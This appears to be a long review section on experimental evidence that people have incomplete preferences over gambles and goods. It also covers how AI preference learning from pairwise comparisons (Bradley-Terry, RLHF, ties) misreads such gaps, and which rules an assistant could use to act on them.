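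The researchers say that people can reveal incomplete preferences directly, by saying they don't know, or indirectly, by stating a strict preference when free to say "I don't know" and then making the opposite choice when they have to pick. Participants reversed 14% of their strict preferences in this way, and 95% reversed at least one. If these reversals count as incompleteness, up to 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

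That figure depends heavily on the number of questions. A typical participant stated about 45 strict preferences. If someone with complete preferences makes a random slip on 5% of such questions, their chance of at least one reversal is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. In a long enough experiment, almost everyone's preferences will therefore look incomplete, even if they have a full ranking.

Nielsen and Rigotti have a better argument for the indirect interpretation. The more often some people said "I don't know" about a comparison, the more often other people reversed their choices on it, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of gambles. Careless mistakes spread evenly across the questions would not produce this pattern. But people with a complete ranking who judge value with some error would also reverse their choices most often, and feel least sure, when two gambles were worth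 nearly the same to them. The correlation shows that some comparisons are hard for many people, but not whether they are hard because preferences are incomplete or because the gambles are close in value. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that random variation in choice could account for the reversals.

### Choosing to randomise

Another substitute for "I cannot rank these" is to let people have their choice made at random. Deliberate randomisation, which means choosing a lottery between the options instead of picking one, is common. Nielsen and Rigotti report that in a 2017 study by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, 70% of people gave varying answers when they faced the same decision several times. Some participants paid a small sum to have the choice made randomly.

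In later work, Agranov and Ortoleva gave people lists that compared a fixed gamble with a series of alternatives, such as rising sums of money. For each pair, people could pick an option or set the probability of receiving each one. Between 50% and 75% of people randomised in a way that fits imprecise preferences, often over a wide range of sums. Indifference cannot explain a wide range, because an extra dollar would make an indifferent person prefer the money.

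Complete preferences can still explain a choice to randomize if the person likes the mixture itself. Suppose someone can bet on red or on black, and the ball will come from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. Either bet might have poor odds, but if a coin toss decides which bet they hold, their chance of winning is exactly 50%, whatever the mix. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may rank the coin toss above both bets and still have complete preferences. Theorists call preferences convex when a mixture of two options is never worse than both. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data cannot separate convex preferences from incomplete ones.

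Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) tried to distinguish people who randomise because they cannot rank the options from people who randomise as a hedge, by testing whether they would pay to do so. Participants chose repeatedly between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, and could leave the decision to a random device. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of them used the device more than once. In a further experiment, about half of the people who did this were never willing to pay even a small amount for it, while about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl interpret the unwillingness to pay as a sign of incomplete preferences, because people who value the device as a hedge should be willing to pay a little for it, and people who simply cannot rank the options have no such reason to pay. However, someone who values the hedge only slightly might also refuse.

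In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations of why people mix options. The main explanation was stochastic choice, in which a person's choices vary at random. Convex attitudes to risk and incomplete preferences each had some support but explained only a small proportion of the observations. High rates of randomisation are therefore a poor estimate of how many people have incomplete preferences.

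### A range of odds for each of two bets

Halevy and colleagues designed a mechanism that can rule out complete preferences even for people who like to mix options. Participants saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone prefers winning to losing, so any difficulty ranking the bets must come from imprecise beliefs about the shapes rather than imprecise tastes.

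Participants answered three questions about each pair of shapes. One asked them to compare the bet on the left shape with lotteries for the same prize, whose chance of winning ran from 0% to 100%. They could answer with a single figure or with a range. Another question asked the same about the bet on the right shape. Suppose a person reports a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. If one of these questions determines their payment, the computer draws a lottery at random and the person receives the following:

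| Chance of winning the lottery | What the person receives |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | The bet on the shape |
| 45% to 55% | The bet or the lottery, with equal chances |
| Above 55% | The lottery |

The remaining question asked them to choose between the two bets directly. They could commit to one shape, or they could fill an urn with 100 balls in two colours and let a draw from it decide which bet they held. Suppose this person uses 50 balls of each colour.

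Someone with the standard kind of complete preferences, who attaches one probability to each bet, would give single figures that add up to 100%. Someone who is cautious about unknown odds might report ranges, but the two ranges of 45% to 55% are too high for complete and convex preferences. The argument takes four steps:

1. When the lottery has a 54% chance of winning, the person chooses an even mixture of the lottery and the left bet. If their preferences are complete, they find this mixture at least as good as the lottery.
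2. For the same reason, they find an even mixture of the lottery and the right bet at least as good as the lottery.
3. If their preferences are convex, a coin toss between these two mixtures must also be at least as good as the lottery.
4. The coin toss gives them the lottery half the time and each bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one of the bets wins, so their overall chance is half of 54% plus 25%, which is 52%.

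The person would therefore have to find a 52% chance of the prize at least as good as a 54% chance. Nobody who wants the prize would accept this, so one of the assumptions must be false. Halevy and colleagues argue that it is most likely completeness. If the person had reported 35% to 45% for both bets, their answers would have been compatible with complete preferences, because someone who dislikes unknown odds gives both bets a low value.

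Bewley's model of incomplete preferences easily fits the original answers. Someone who thinks the left shape's chance of being larger is between 45% and 55% must think the same of the right shape. They cannot rank either bet against a lottery with a chance of winning in that range, or the two bets against each other, so they randomise each time. Under Bewley's own rule they would keep the status quo, but the experiment has none, so the researchers assume they randomise instead.

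The experiment had 218 participants, all students at the University of Toronto, who each completed 12 rounds of three questions. The answers divide as follows:

| Answers in the round | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| Two single figures that fit the standard theory | 53% |
| Two single figures that do not | 6% |
| At least one range, compatible with complete and convex preferences | 23% |
| At least one range, incompatible with them | 18% |

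Most participants moved between these categories. 73% gave incompatible answers in at least one round and 42% in three or more, while 12% gave answers that fitted the standard theory throughout. The researchers included three easy rounds to check understanding. Among participants who answered those correctly, 62% gave incompatible answers in at least one of the other nine rounds, and 30% in three or more.

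The mechanism also helps distinguish between reasons for randomising. Participants mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. In about 32% of those rounds, they had given exactly 50% for both bets, which indicates indifference. Convex preferences could explain another 38%, and the remaining 30% fitted neither explanation. Halevy and colleagues regard the 30% as a lower bound on incompleteness, because a person with incomplete preferences can also give answers that happen to fit complete preferences.

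But some of the incompatible answers are weaker evidence than others. The argument about the two ranges rules out complete and convex preferences in only about 18% of the rounds with a range, or 7% of all rounds. The other rejections come from a mismatch between a range and the direct choice of bet, and some possible mismatches are no easier to explain with incomplete preferences. For example, a person who gives the right shape a 55% to 75% chance and then splits the bets evenly contradicts Bewley's model too, because every probability in that range favors betting on the right.

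Reporting a range also slightly lowered people's chance of winning. Whatever the true odds, replacing a range with its midpoint would raise a person's overall chance of winning by the square of the range's width, divided by 8. For a range of 27 percentage points, about the average, the gain is 0.9 of a percentage point, worth 27 cents if the question counts. People who did this calculation would never report a range, so the experiment may miss some whose beliefs are imprecise. But because the cost is so small, others could report a range just to express modest doubt about a single best guess.

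The size of the ranges is more informative. If a person's beliefs about one shape run from a to b, Bewley's model implies a range from 1 − b to 1 − a for the other, so the four ends must average 50%. In 51% of the rounds with a range, the average was within one point of 50%. The commonly used models of caution with complete preferences require the two upper ends to add up to at most 100%, but on average they added up to 126%. A symmetrical band of doubt around a best guess would also produce this result, so it is stronger evidence against those models than for Bewley's.

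The best evidence that ranges and ties express different things comes from two pairs of shapes, one of squares and one of rectangles, with almost the same areas in both pairs.

| | Two squares | Two rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who bet correctly | 58% | 55% |
| Gave exactly 50% for both bets | 50% | 18% |
| Gave at least one range | 32% | 54% |
| Gave answers incompatible with complete and convex preferences | 19% | 28% |

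Participants were about equally good at finding the larger shape in pairs of squares and pairs of rectangles, but they gave ranges more often for rectangles. They could compare squares by looking at one side, whereas for rectangles they had to weigh height against width. If people gave ranges only because a comparison was close, they should have given as many for squares as for rectangles. The result fits the idea that gaps arise when people have to combine several attributes, as in the choice between law and music.

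The students, however, were unsure about a fact. They could have used a ruler to find out which bet to take, but people have no way to measure how much a free hour is worth to them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can fail to rank bets because their beliefs are imprecise, but it does not show how often they fail to rank goods because their tastes are imprecise.

### Separating ties from gaps in choices between goods

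If people often find different goods exactly equal, ties could explain much of the inconsistency that researchers attribute to incomplete preferences. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) looked for ties by letting people choose several options at once. The analysis covered 138 participants, who saw 50 menus made from six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. One menu determined each participant's reward. Participants who had chosen everything on it received a pair at random, while those who had chosen only some of the pairs picked one at the end and lost £1.20 if they had not chosen it earlier. A person with a clear favourite therefore had good reason not to choose everything.

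For 72% of participants, complete preferences fitted at least 35 of their 50 decisions. Of these participants, 83% appeared to be indifferent between at least two different pairs of cards. This seems to contradict the view that exact ties between different things are rare, but participants could not decline to choose, and someone unable to rank two pairs might also have selected both and let chance decide. Adding a pound in cash to one pair would have helped to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank.

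Another experiment gives more direct evidence against incompleteness. Bouacida, whose design Gerasimou describes, offered people menus of paid tasks, added a small payment for each additional task they chose, and then gave them one of the chosen tasks at random. Allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of the choice patterns than complete preferences did. But the experiment used only four tasks, which leaves little room for the patterns that would distinguish the two theories.

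Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, combined multiple choices with a treatment in which people could also avoid or delay choosing, at a small expected cost. One way to tell from such data whether two options are equal or incomparable is to compare each with a third. Exactly equal options must compare in the same way with every other option, but if two options are incomparable, a third may be better than one of them and impossible to rank against the other.

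Complete preferences best explained the decisions of 33% of participants, and incomplete preferences best explained those of 22%. Neither fitted the other 45% well. Ties were common in both groups that the models explained, and the incomplete preferences often showed the expected differences between ties and gaps in the ranking. Incompleteness therefore appears in a substantial minority of people even when the analysis allows for indifference. The 2021 and 2026 studies are probably not independent, because both use 50 decisions and the published data for the later one list 141 people who had to choose, the same number as took part in the earlier one.

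### Whether practice fills the gaps

People might start an experiment without a full ranking and work one out as they go. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether practice alone makes people more consistent. In Britain and Germany, 308 participants saw the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, with no feedback. They could decline to choose from a menu at a small expected cost.

By the last round, a complete ranking with no ties could explain all the choices of 57.5% of participants, nearly twice the share in the first round. The share whose choices also satisfied expected utility theory rose to 40%. Participants also decided faster. About a quarter had a consistent ranking across all 75 decisions, and roughly half of those were indifferent between at least two lotteries. Participants who became consistent during the experiment scored higher on cognitive ability tests than those who never did.

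Participants deferred infrequently, and at about the same rate in every round. If practice had filled gaps that they were aware of, they should have deferred often at the start and less often later. For most participants, the likelier explanation is that they had few gaps in their preferences over these lotteries to begin with, and that their early inconsistencies came from mistakes or from not yet having thought hard about the options. A small amount of deferral persisted, mainly on menus with complicated lotteries or with no lottery that was clearly better than the rest. If these deferrals reflected gaps in preferences, the gaps remained after five attempts.

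Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found some evidence of learning. The students who had to choose a headset from every menu became more consistent during the experiment, and the difference between them and the students who could defer seemed to shrink. Because the students who had to choose could not report being unable to rank the headsets, their growing consistency could mean that they discovered what they liked or that they settled on a rule such as "take the wireless one".

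Such a rule lets people choose even though they still cannot rank the options. Participants in the repeated lottery experiment could likewise have repeated their first-round choices and never needed to defer. Showing them unfamiliar lotteries after the fifth round would test for this. People who had worked out how much risk they wanted to take should remain consistent, while those who had only been repeating earlier choices would have none to repeat.

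## Errors AI systems make when they infer complete preferences

Someone who cannot rank two headsets can still choose between them by a rule, and an observer who sees only the choices will infer a preference. Developers of AI systems often see only choices too. To teach a system what people want, they show raters two outputs, record which one each rater picks, and fit a model that gives every output a single score. These scores form a complete ranking, so the model cannot represent any gaps in the raters' preferences.

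### From comparisons to scores

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace back to a 1928 paper on chess. If options i and j have scores r(i) and r(j), then

chance of choosing i over j = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

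Developers use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to adapt chatbots to people's judgements. They fit a reward model, which can score any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that, with those scores, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Two sets of choices over the same comparisons therefore produce the same scores if each option has the same number of wins in both, regardless of which options it beat.

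### A weakened preference and an invented one

Suppose raters compare three answers to a question. Answer A is short and contains a spelling mistake, A+ is the same answer with the mistake corrected, and B is long and thorough. Raters choose A+ over A 95% of the time, but split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. This is the pattern of the small-improvement test. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A+ wins 145 times, B 100 times and A 55 times. The best-fitting scores are 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

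| Comparison | Raters' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The model understates the raters' one firm preference, for A+ over A, and adds two they did not show, for A+ over B and for B over A. It cannot match all three results because it requires the odds of choosing A+ over A to equal the odds of A+ over B times the odds of B over A. The raters split evenly on both pairs that include B, which would imply odds of 1 to 1 for A+ over A, but the actual odds were 19 to 1. The fitted scores are a compromise, with odds of nearly 2 to 1 for each pair that includes B and nearly 4 to 1 for A+ over A.

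Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when choices do not fit the model, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare more often. If raters compared A+ with A ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the model would predict 92% for that pair, close to the truth, but 78% for the two pairs on which raters were evenly split. If they compared A+ with A only a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, it would predict 57% for that pair and 54% for the other two. The strength of the false preference therefore depends on how often developers showed raters each pair.

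Quite different behaviour can also produce the same scores. Suppose raters always chose A+ over A, but chose A over B 55% of the time and B over A+ 55% of the time. Their majority choices would form a cycle, but each answer would win as many comparisons as before and so get the same score.

Ranking A+ first, B second and A third is a valid completion, because it keeps the raters' firm preference and fills in the other pairs. The error is in the size of the differences between the scores. The invented preference for A+ over B counts for half as much as the firm preference for A+ over A. A system that added up scores across many answers would therefore leave one spelling mistake uncorrected if this let it replace three long answers with short ones, even though raters care about the mistake and are evenly split on length.

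Replacing Bradley–Terry with another single-score formula would not solve the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they must choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those two shares. Every model that gives each option one score and adds the same kind of random noise to each score satisfies this condition. Since the raters choose A+ over A 95% of the time and A over B 50% of the time, any such model would have to predict that they choose A+ over B at least 95% of the time. Language models, which developers also use as judges, violated the condition in every dataset tested.

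### Other sources of an even split

Raters could also split evenly because they disagree with each other. If half always prefer thorough answers and the other half always prefer short ones, each rater can have complete preferences and the totals will be the same. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that different kinds of rater cannot be identified from their pooled pairwise choices, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

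Asking the same rater twice can help distinguish disagreement between raters from one rater's indecision. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. When they had first called one answer "much better", they favoured it again 73.9% of the time. When they had called it "slightly better", they did so 58.6% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random choice. The researchers used only the "much better" judgements to test their models. The sample was small, and a rater with a complete ranking who sometimes makes errors would also waver most over small differences. But disagreement between raters cannot explain why individuals changed their own answers.

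### Two readings of a refusal

Refusals create a similar problem for an AI assistant that learns from what its user buys and sells. Suppose someone would pay at most $2 for a mug but, if they owned it, would sell it for no less than $5. In the simple model of loss aversion, these prices imply that the mug is worth $3.16 to them and that losses weigh 1.58 times as much as gains. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, derives such a gap from loss aversion with complete and transitive preferences. But the person may instead be unable to rank the mug against any sum between $2 and $5, and so keep what they have.

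As with the earlier prices of $3 and $7, the two readings predict different behaviour when the person owns nothing or faces a gamble.

| Situation | Loss averse | Unsure between $2 and $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Owns neither, and can have the mug or $3 | Takes the mug | No preference |
| Owns neither, and can have the mug or $3.50 | Takes the money | No preference |
| Can accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 | Refuses | May accept |

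An assistant that wrongly assumed loss aversion might sell the mug for $4, reasoning that the owner's true value is $3.16 and that their refusal is a bias. It might also apply the loss-aversion weight of 1.58 to other decisions and keep the owner out of investments they would have liked. The American surveys described earlier found almost no link between the price gap and aversion to losses in gambles, so applying the weight elsewhere would be unsafe for most people.

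The assistant could tell the readings apart by asking for the two cutoffs from the mug study by Sher and colleagues. If the person owned neither the mug nor the money, above what sum would they take the money, and below what sum would they take the mug? A loss-averse person should answer about $3.16 to both questions, an unsure person $5 and $2, and someone who follows cautious utility about $2 to both.

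### How forced choices make a rational person look irrational

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forcing a person to choose distorts what a system concludes about that person as well as about the options. In their example, a person has two utility functions that disagree about the options. When forced to choose, the person combines the two functions using a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next.

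Suppose a person choosing between careers in law and music has two views of what a weekly free hour is worth. If it is worth $1,000 a year, law is $5,000 better than music, and if it is worth $3,000, law is $5,000 worse. The weight the person gives the first view averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They pick law whenever that weight is above one half, which happens about 84% of the time. Adding $10 to the lawyer's salary hardly changes that percentage. But between two law jobs that differ only by $10 in salary, the person always picks the better-paid one, because both views favour it.

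An observer who assumes the person has one utility function would find these choices odd. On the average weight, law beats music by $1,000, yet the person goes against that ranking 16% of the time while never making a mistake when the difference is only $10. Under the standard model, such reversals are errors of a constant size, so the person is only partly rational. In the framework of Benavoli and his co-authors, a system that is certain of someone's goals and treats them as prone to error has no reason to defer to them.

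Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person can look irrational under forced choice, but they do not show how often this happens. Their proof therefore does not establish their conclusion that the current procedure for aligning AI with human values is "flawed from the start". Someone who always used the same weight would choose consistently and appear to have complete preferences. Their formula also describes a person with a complete ranking who makes larger errors when options involve a trade-off, so forced choices alone could not show that the preferences were incomplete. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes the general point that behavioural data rarely distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones or from uncertainty.

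The researchers propose letting people select both options when neither is better on every view. In a simulation, 100 such choices were enough for a program to recover the shape of two hidden utility functions. But the simulated person followed the rule without error. A real person might also select both options because they have one utility function and cannot tell two close values apart, a case the researchers model separately.

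### Modelling indecision over kidneys

In an earlier attempt to learn from indecision, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020, *Indecision Modeling*) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first study, 60 participants had to choose a patient in each of 15 questions, and 62 others could also answer "flip a coin".

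| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When people had to choose between two patients, the more popular patients received 83% of the votes. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, they received 89% if the flips are discarded and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Both figures differ from 83% by a statistically significant amount, so neither simple treatment of indecision reproduces what people do when they must choose. If the groups were otherwise alike, the people who wanted a coin flip would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced to choose, so many of them apparently had a leaning that they did not want to act on.

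Choosing a coin flip is a poor measure of incomplete preferences. McElfresh and his co-authors report that when the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most preferred a coin flip if they could have one. They had no competing features to weigh. They may have thought the difference too small to decide who gets a kidney, or thought a lottery fairer, and either view is compatible with a complete ranking that includes the lottery.

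In the second study, each participant answered 40 questions. The researchers fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. The table covers the 106 people who used the coin at least once. Its last column shows the median test result as the probability that the model gave to a typical new answer.

| Model | When the person is indecisive | People it fitted best | Probability of a new answer |
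|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients have nearly equal value | 29 | 43% |
| Both attractive | Both patients have a high value | 22 | 44% |
| Large difference | One patient has a much higher value | 11 | 41% |
| Neither attractive | Both patients have a low value | 8 | 41% |
| Conflict | Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 | 39% |
| Standard logit | No specific cause | 5 | 41% |
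| Neural network | No specific cause | 30 | 32% |
| Random answers | At random | 1 | 33% |

No single cause of indecision fitted everyone, and the best models predicted only slightly better than the standard one. The neural network fitted some people very well but predicted the typical person's answers worse than random guessing, probably because 20 answers are too few to train it. Modelling indecision also improved predictions for participants who had to choose and so could not express indecision. For them, the small-difference model gave a typical new answer a probability of 63%, against 58% for the standard logit.

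Of these models, the conflict model is the closest to incomplete preferences, and it was not the best fit for anyone. But it describes a person who can make no trade-offs, whereas someone with a range of exchange rates can rank a much younger patient above one who drinks slightly less. The study did not test a model with such a range. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025), models the simplifying rules people use in kidney decisions, such as noticing only whether a patient has any dependents. It returns to forced answers, so each recorded decision is for one patient or the other.

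### Ties and "not sure" answers

Newer methods often let raters report a tie, but this does not solve the problem if the model treats a tie as equality. In the example of the three answers, counting a tie as half a win for each side gives the same scores as an even split. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, so that it can handle ties. Training pushes the scores of each tied pair together. If raters called B a tie with both A and A+, this would also pull the scores of A and A+ together and weaken the preference raters did have between them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) adds ties to the Bradley–Terry model and notes that it had no real human data with ties to learn from.

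The labels often combine different states of mind. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses one label for raters who find two answers about equal and raters who are unsure which is better. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a separate label for ties, but groups "both bad" with "cannot judge". A developer could not tell from either set of labels which pairs raters were unable to rank.

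Discarding ties avoids treating them as equality. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (*Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, 2025) studied three collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Rating systems predicted later votes, including draws, slightly better when they ignored draws in updating the chatbots' ratings. The average relative gains were 0.5% to 3%. Draws were more common on very easy and highly objective questions, and had little to do with how close the two chatbots' ratings were. This is evidence that a draw does not show two chatbots to be equally good, but not that the answers are incomparable, since two correct answers to an easy question may well be equally good.

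Discarding the ties also loses information. The remaining data on the three answers would correctly show the firm preference for A+ over A but contain nothing about B. Comparisons with other answers would then determine B's score, and the system would again treat any difference in scores as a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which examines language models' own preferences, leaves answers of "equal" and "depends" out of its rankings but reports how common they were, so readers can see how much the rankings omit.

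AI systems may learn preferences better if they treat indecision as information. In the simulations of *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), letting people report indecision avoided the distortions that forced answers cause and greatly sped up learning, even when the reports did not separate indifference from conflict. However, the simulated people reported indecision as the model assumed, and the participants in the kidney study may not have.

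A language model may fill in gaps in a person's preferences even when it is told exactly which preferences the person has. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions that the lists did not always settle. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and are no longer the most capable, were far less accurate on the unsettled questions. When neither of two bundles of goods was better item by item, all four almost always favoured the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even against a bundle of 20 other items, and they rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

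When models were asked which of two items a person preferred, adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unsettled cases, but it led Claude to give that answer even when the stated preferences implied a ranking. These tests concern missing information, and a person may have a preference that cannot be inferred from their list. But a system that cannot recognise a gap in a written list is unlikely to recognise one in a record of choices.

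### Where forced choices may be good enough

Forced choices have practical advantages over asking people to describe what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 that saw only the choices correctly predicted 74% of each person's later choices on average. An agent that saw only the instructions predicted 71%, and one with no information about the person predicted 65%. Two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

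The comparison is weak evidence about gaps in people's preferences, because participants had to pick a lottery every time. Someone who wrote "I can't decide between these" would still have had to choose, and the agent would have been right or wrong by luck. On the hard questions, the agents predicted only 69% and 66% of choices correctly. Most of those questions were based on ones from Agranov and Ortoleva's 2017 experiment, where people often changed their answers when a question was repeated, so some of the errors may be on choices that no agent could have predicted. Repeating a few questions would have shown how many errors were of this kind.

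A defender of forced choice can also point out that gaps were rare in simple tasks, at about 3% of pairs of gambles in Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment. If people choose at random on 3% of pairs, a system that predicts all their other choices perfectly will be wrong about 1.5% of the time. Even those errors would do them little harm, since neither option is worse by their own judgement. For choices like these, asking about gaps is probably not worth the extra effort.

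The reply is weaker for the judgements that developers most often collect. Long answers differ in accuracy, tone, length and detail, so comparing them is more like choosing a career than choosing between two small gambles. Participants wanted a coin flip in 30% of kidney decisions, and at least 30% of the chatbot votes were draws. Fairness explains some of the coin flips and easy questions explain some of the draws, so neither figure measures incomparability, but they give no reason to expect a rate as low as 3%. Developers could check how common incomparability is by letting a sample of raters choose "equally good" or "cannot rank", then slightly improving one answer in each pair that got one of those responses and asking again. If raters nearly always preferred the improved answer, forced choices would lose little information.

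## How an AI system could act on incomplete preferences

Even after asking the right questions, an assistant will sometimes find that a person cannot rank two options, and it may have to act anyway. Suppose it renews a person's health insurance every year. A flexible plan costs $4,000 and covers any doctor, while a cheaper plan costs $3,000 and covers only doctors in its network. The person has two views of what a free choice of doctor is worth. On the first, it is worth $600 a year, so the cheaper plan is $400 better, and on the second, it is worth $1,600, so the flexible plan is $600 better.

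The assistant should not override the preferences the person does have. If the flexible plan cost $4,700, for example, it would be worse than the cheaper one on both views. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) builds this requirement into a theory that gives each person two rankings. The first is incomplete and contains the preferences the person could convince others are right. The second is complete and covers every choice the person makes, including those that others merely cannot show to be wrong. A condition called Consistency requires the second ranking to keep every preference in the first. It does not specify how to fill in the rest, and five simple rules fill it in differently.

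| Rule | If the person has the flexible plan | If the person has the cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | Flexible | Cheaper |
| Ask or wait | Flexible until the person decides | Cheaper until the person decides |
| Take the best worst case | Cheaper | Cheaper |
| Average the two views equally, in dollars | Flexible | Flexible |
| Pick arbitrarily and stay consistent | Either | Either |

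### Keeping the current plan

To keep the status quo, the assistant needs to know only what the person has and whether an alternative is better on both views. This rule prevents a series of trades that ends in something clearly worse, but it gives power to whoever sets the default. Assistants will leave new staff in whichever plan their employer enrols them in, whether that is the flexible plan or the cheaper one. The flexible plan's insurer also gains power, because a person on that plan leaves only when it costs at least $1,600 more than the other. The insurer could therefore raise the premium by almost $600 and keep the customer.

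Someone who controls the default could cause the loss that the rule is supposed to prevent. Suppose an insurer moves a customer from the flexible plan to the cheaper one, and a year later moves them back, when the flexible plan costs $4,400. The assistant accepts both changes because neither default is clearly worse than the alternative available at the time. The customer ends up with the original plan for $400 more. The rule doesn't prevent this because it covers exchanges that the assistant makes, and the insurer made these. The assistant could partly fix the problem by treating a default set by an interested party as an offer and comparing it with the plan the person last chose.

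### Asking or waiting

Asking leaves the decision with the person, and waiting gives them time to learn something that might settle it. Both work only while the options stay open. If the enrolment deadline passes and the person ends up uninsured, they may be worse off on both views than with either plan, so the assistant has to treat waiting as a third option with its own drawbacks.

If the person cannot rank the plans, their answer will be as arbitrary as any other forced choice. The assistant should carry out the plan they pick, but not record their answer as evidence of how much they value free choice.

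How often an assistant asks also depends on incentives. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with a single utility function and show that, if messages carry a penalty, an assistant that is certain of the person's utility never asks, even when the person makes no mistakes. They conclude that people who want to keep control should not penalise an assistant for asking. They also point out that companies that charge per use have the opposite incentive, because they profit when people interact with the assistant more often.

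### Taking the best worst case

Gilboa and colleagues derive the worst-case rule from Consistency, a second condition called Caution, and some standard conditions. Under Caution, a person treats a sure option as at least as good as an uncertain one unless they are confident that the uncertain one is at least as good. Under the worst-case rule, the person values each option by its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities they consider possible. The theory concerns imprecise beliefs and assumes that people can rank outcomes they are certain to get.

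To use this rule, an AI system has to know why the person is unsure. Suppose they know what each plan is worth in each situation, but not how likely they are to need a specialist outside the network, which would cost $10,000 under the cheaper plan. If they think the chance is between 6% and 16%, the cheaper plan's expected cost is between $3,600 and $4,600. The flexible plan costs $4,000 whatever happens, so it has the better worst case.

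If the person is instead unsure how much they value free choice, as in the original example, the cheaper plan costs $3,000 on both views. The flexible plan costs $3,400 or $2,400 after subtracting the value of free choice. The cheaper plan now has the better worst case, although the plans still differ by $400 or $600. The choice also depends on the person's current plan if the assistant measures gains and losses from it, as cautious utility does. Switching either way is then a loss in the worst case, so the assistant keeps whichever plan the person has.

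The rule limits how badly a choice can turn out on any one view, but it can give up a large gain on another. If the flexible plan cost $3,601, it would be $1 worse on one view and $999 better on the other, and the rule would still pick the cheaper plan. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that critics often call worst-case reasoning unreasonable. Without Caution, a person's final choices could depend on only some of the probabilities they consider possible, or even just one, though picking one may seem arbitrary. *From Preferences to Choice* (Girlanda, 2014) extends the theory to someone who considers several ways of completing their ranking and whose attitude to those ways affects the result. An assistant would then have to learn that attitude as well.

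### Averaging the two views

Averaging takes both views into account and always gives an answer, but it needs weights that the person never supplied. The assistant picks the flexible plan if it gives the $1,600 view a weight above 40%, and the cheaper plan if the weight is below 40%. Past choices may not reveal a stable weight. *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2016) describes people whose weights vary with the circumstances of the decision, such as their mood or what they already own.

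The effect of equal weights depends on the unit of measurement, so they are not neutral. The assistant could measure the flexible plan's advantage in dollars, or it could measure it in years of free choice by asking how many such years the extra $1,000 is worth.

| Advantage of the flexible plan | If free choice is worth $600 | If free choice is worth $1,600 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | −$400 | +$600 | +$100 |
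| In years of free choice | −0.67 | +0.38 | −0.15 |

Both rows describe the same person and the same plans, but equal weights rank the flexible plan higher in the first row and the cheaper plan higher in the second. So a developer who chooses dollars for convenience has already influenced the decision.

### Picking arbitrarily and staying consistent

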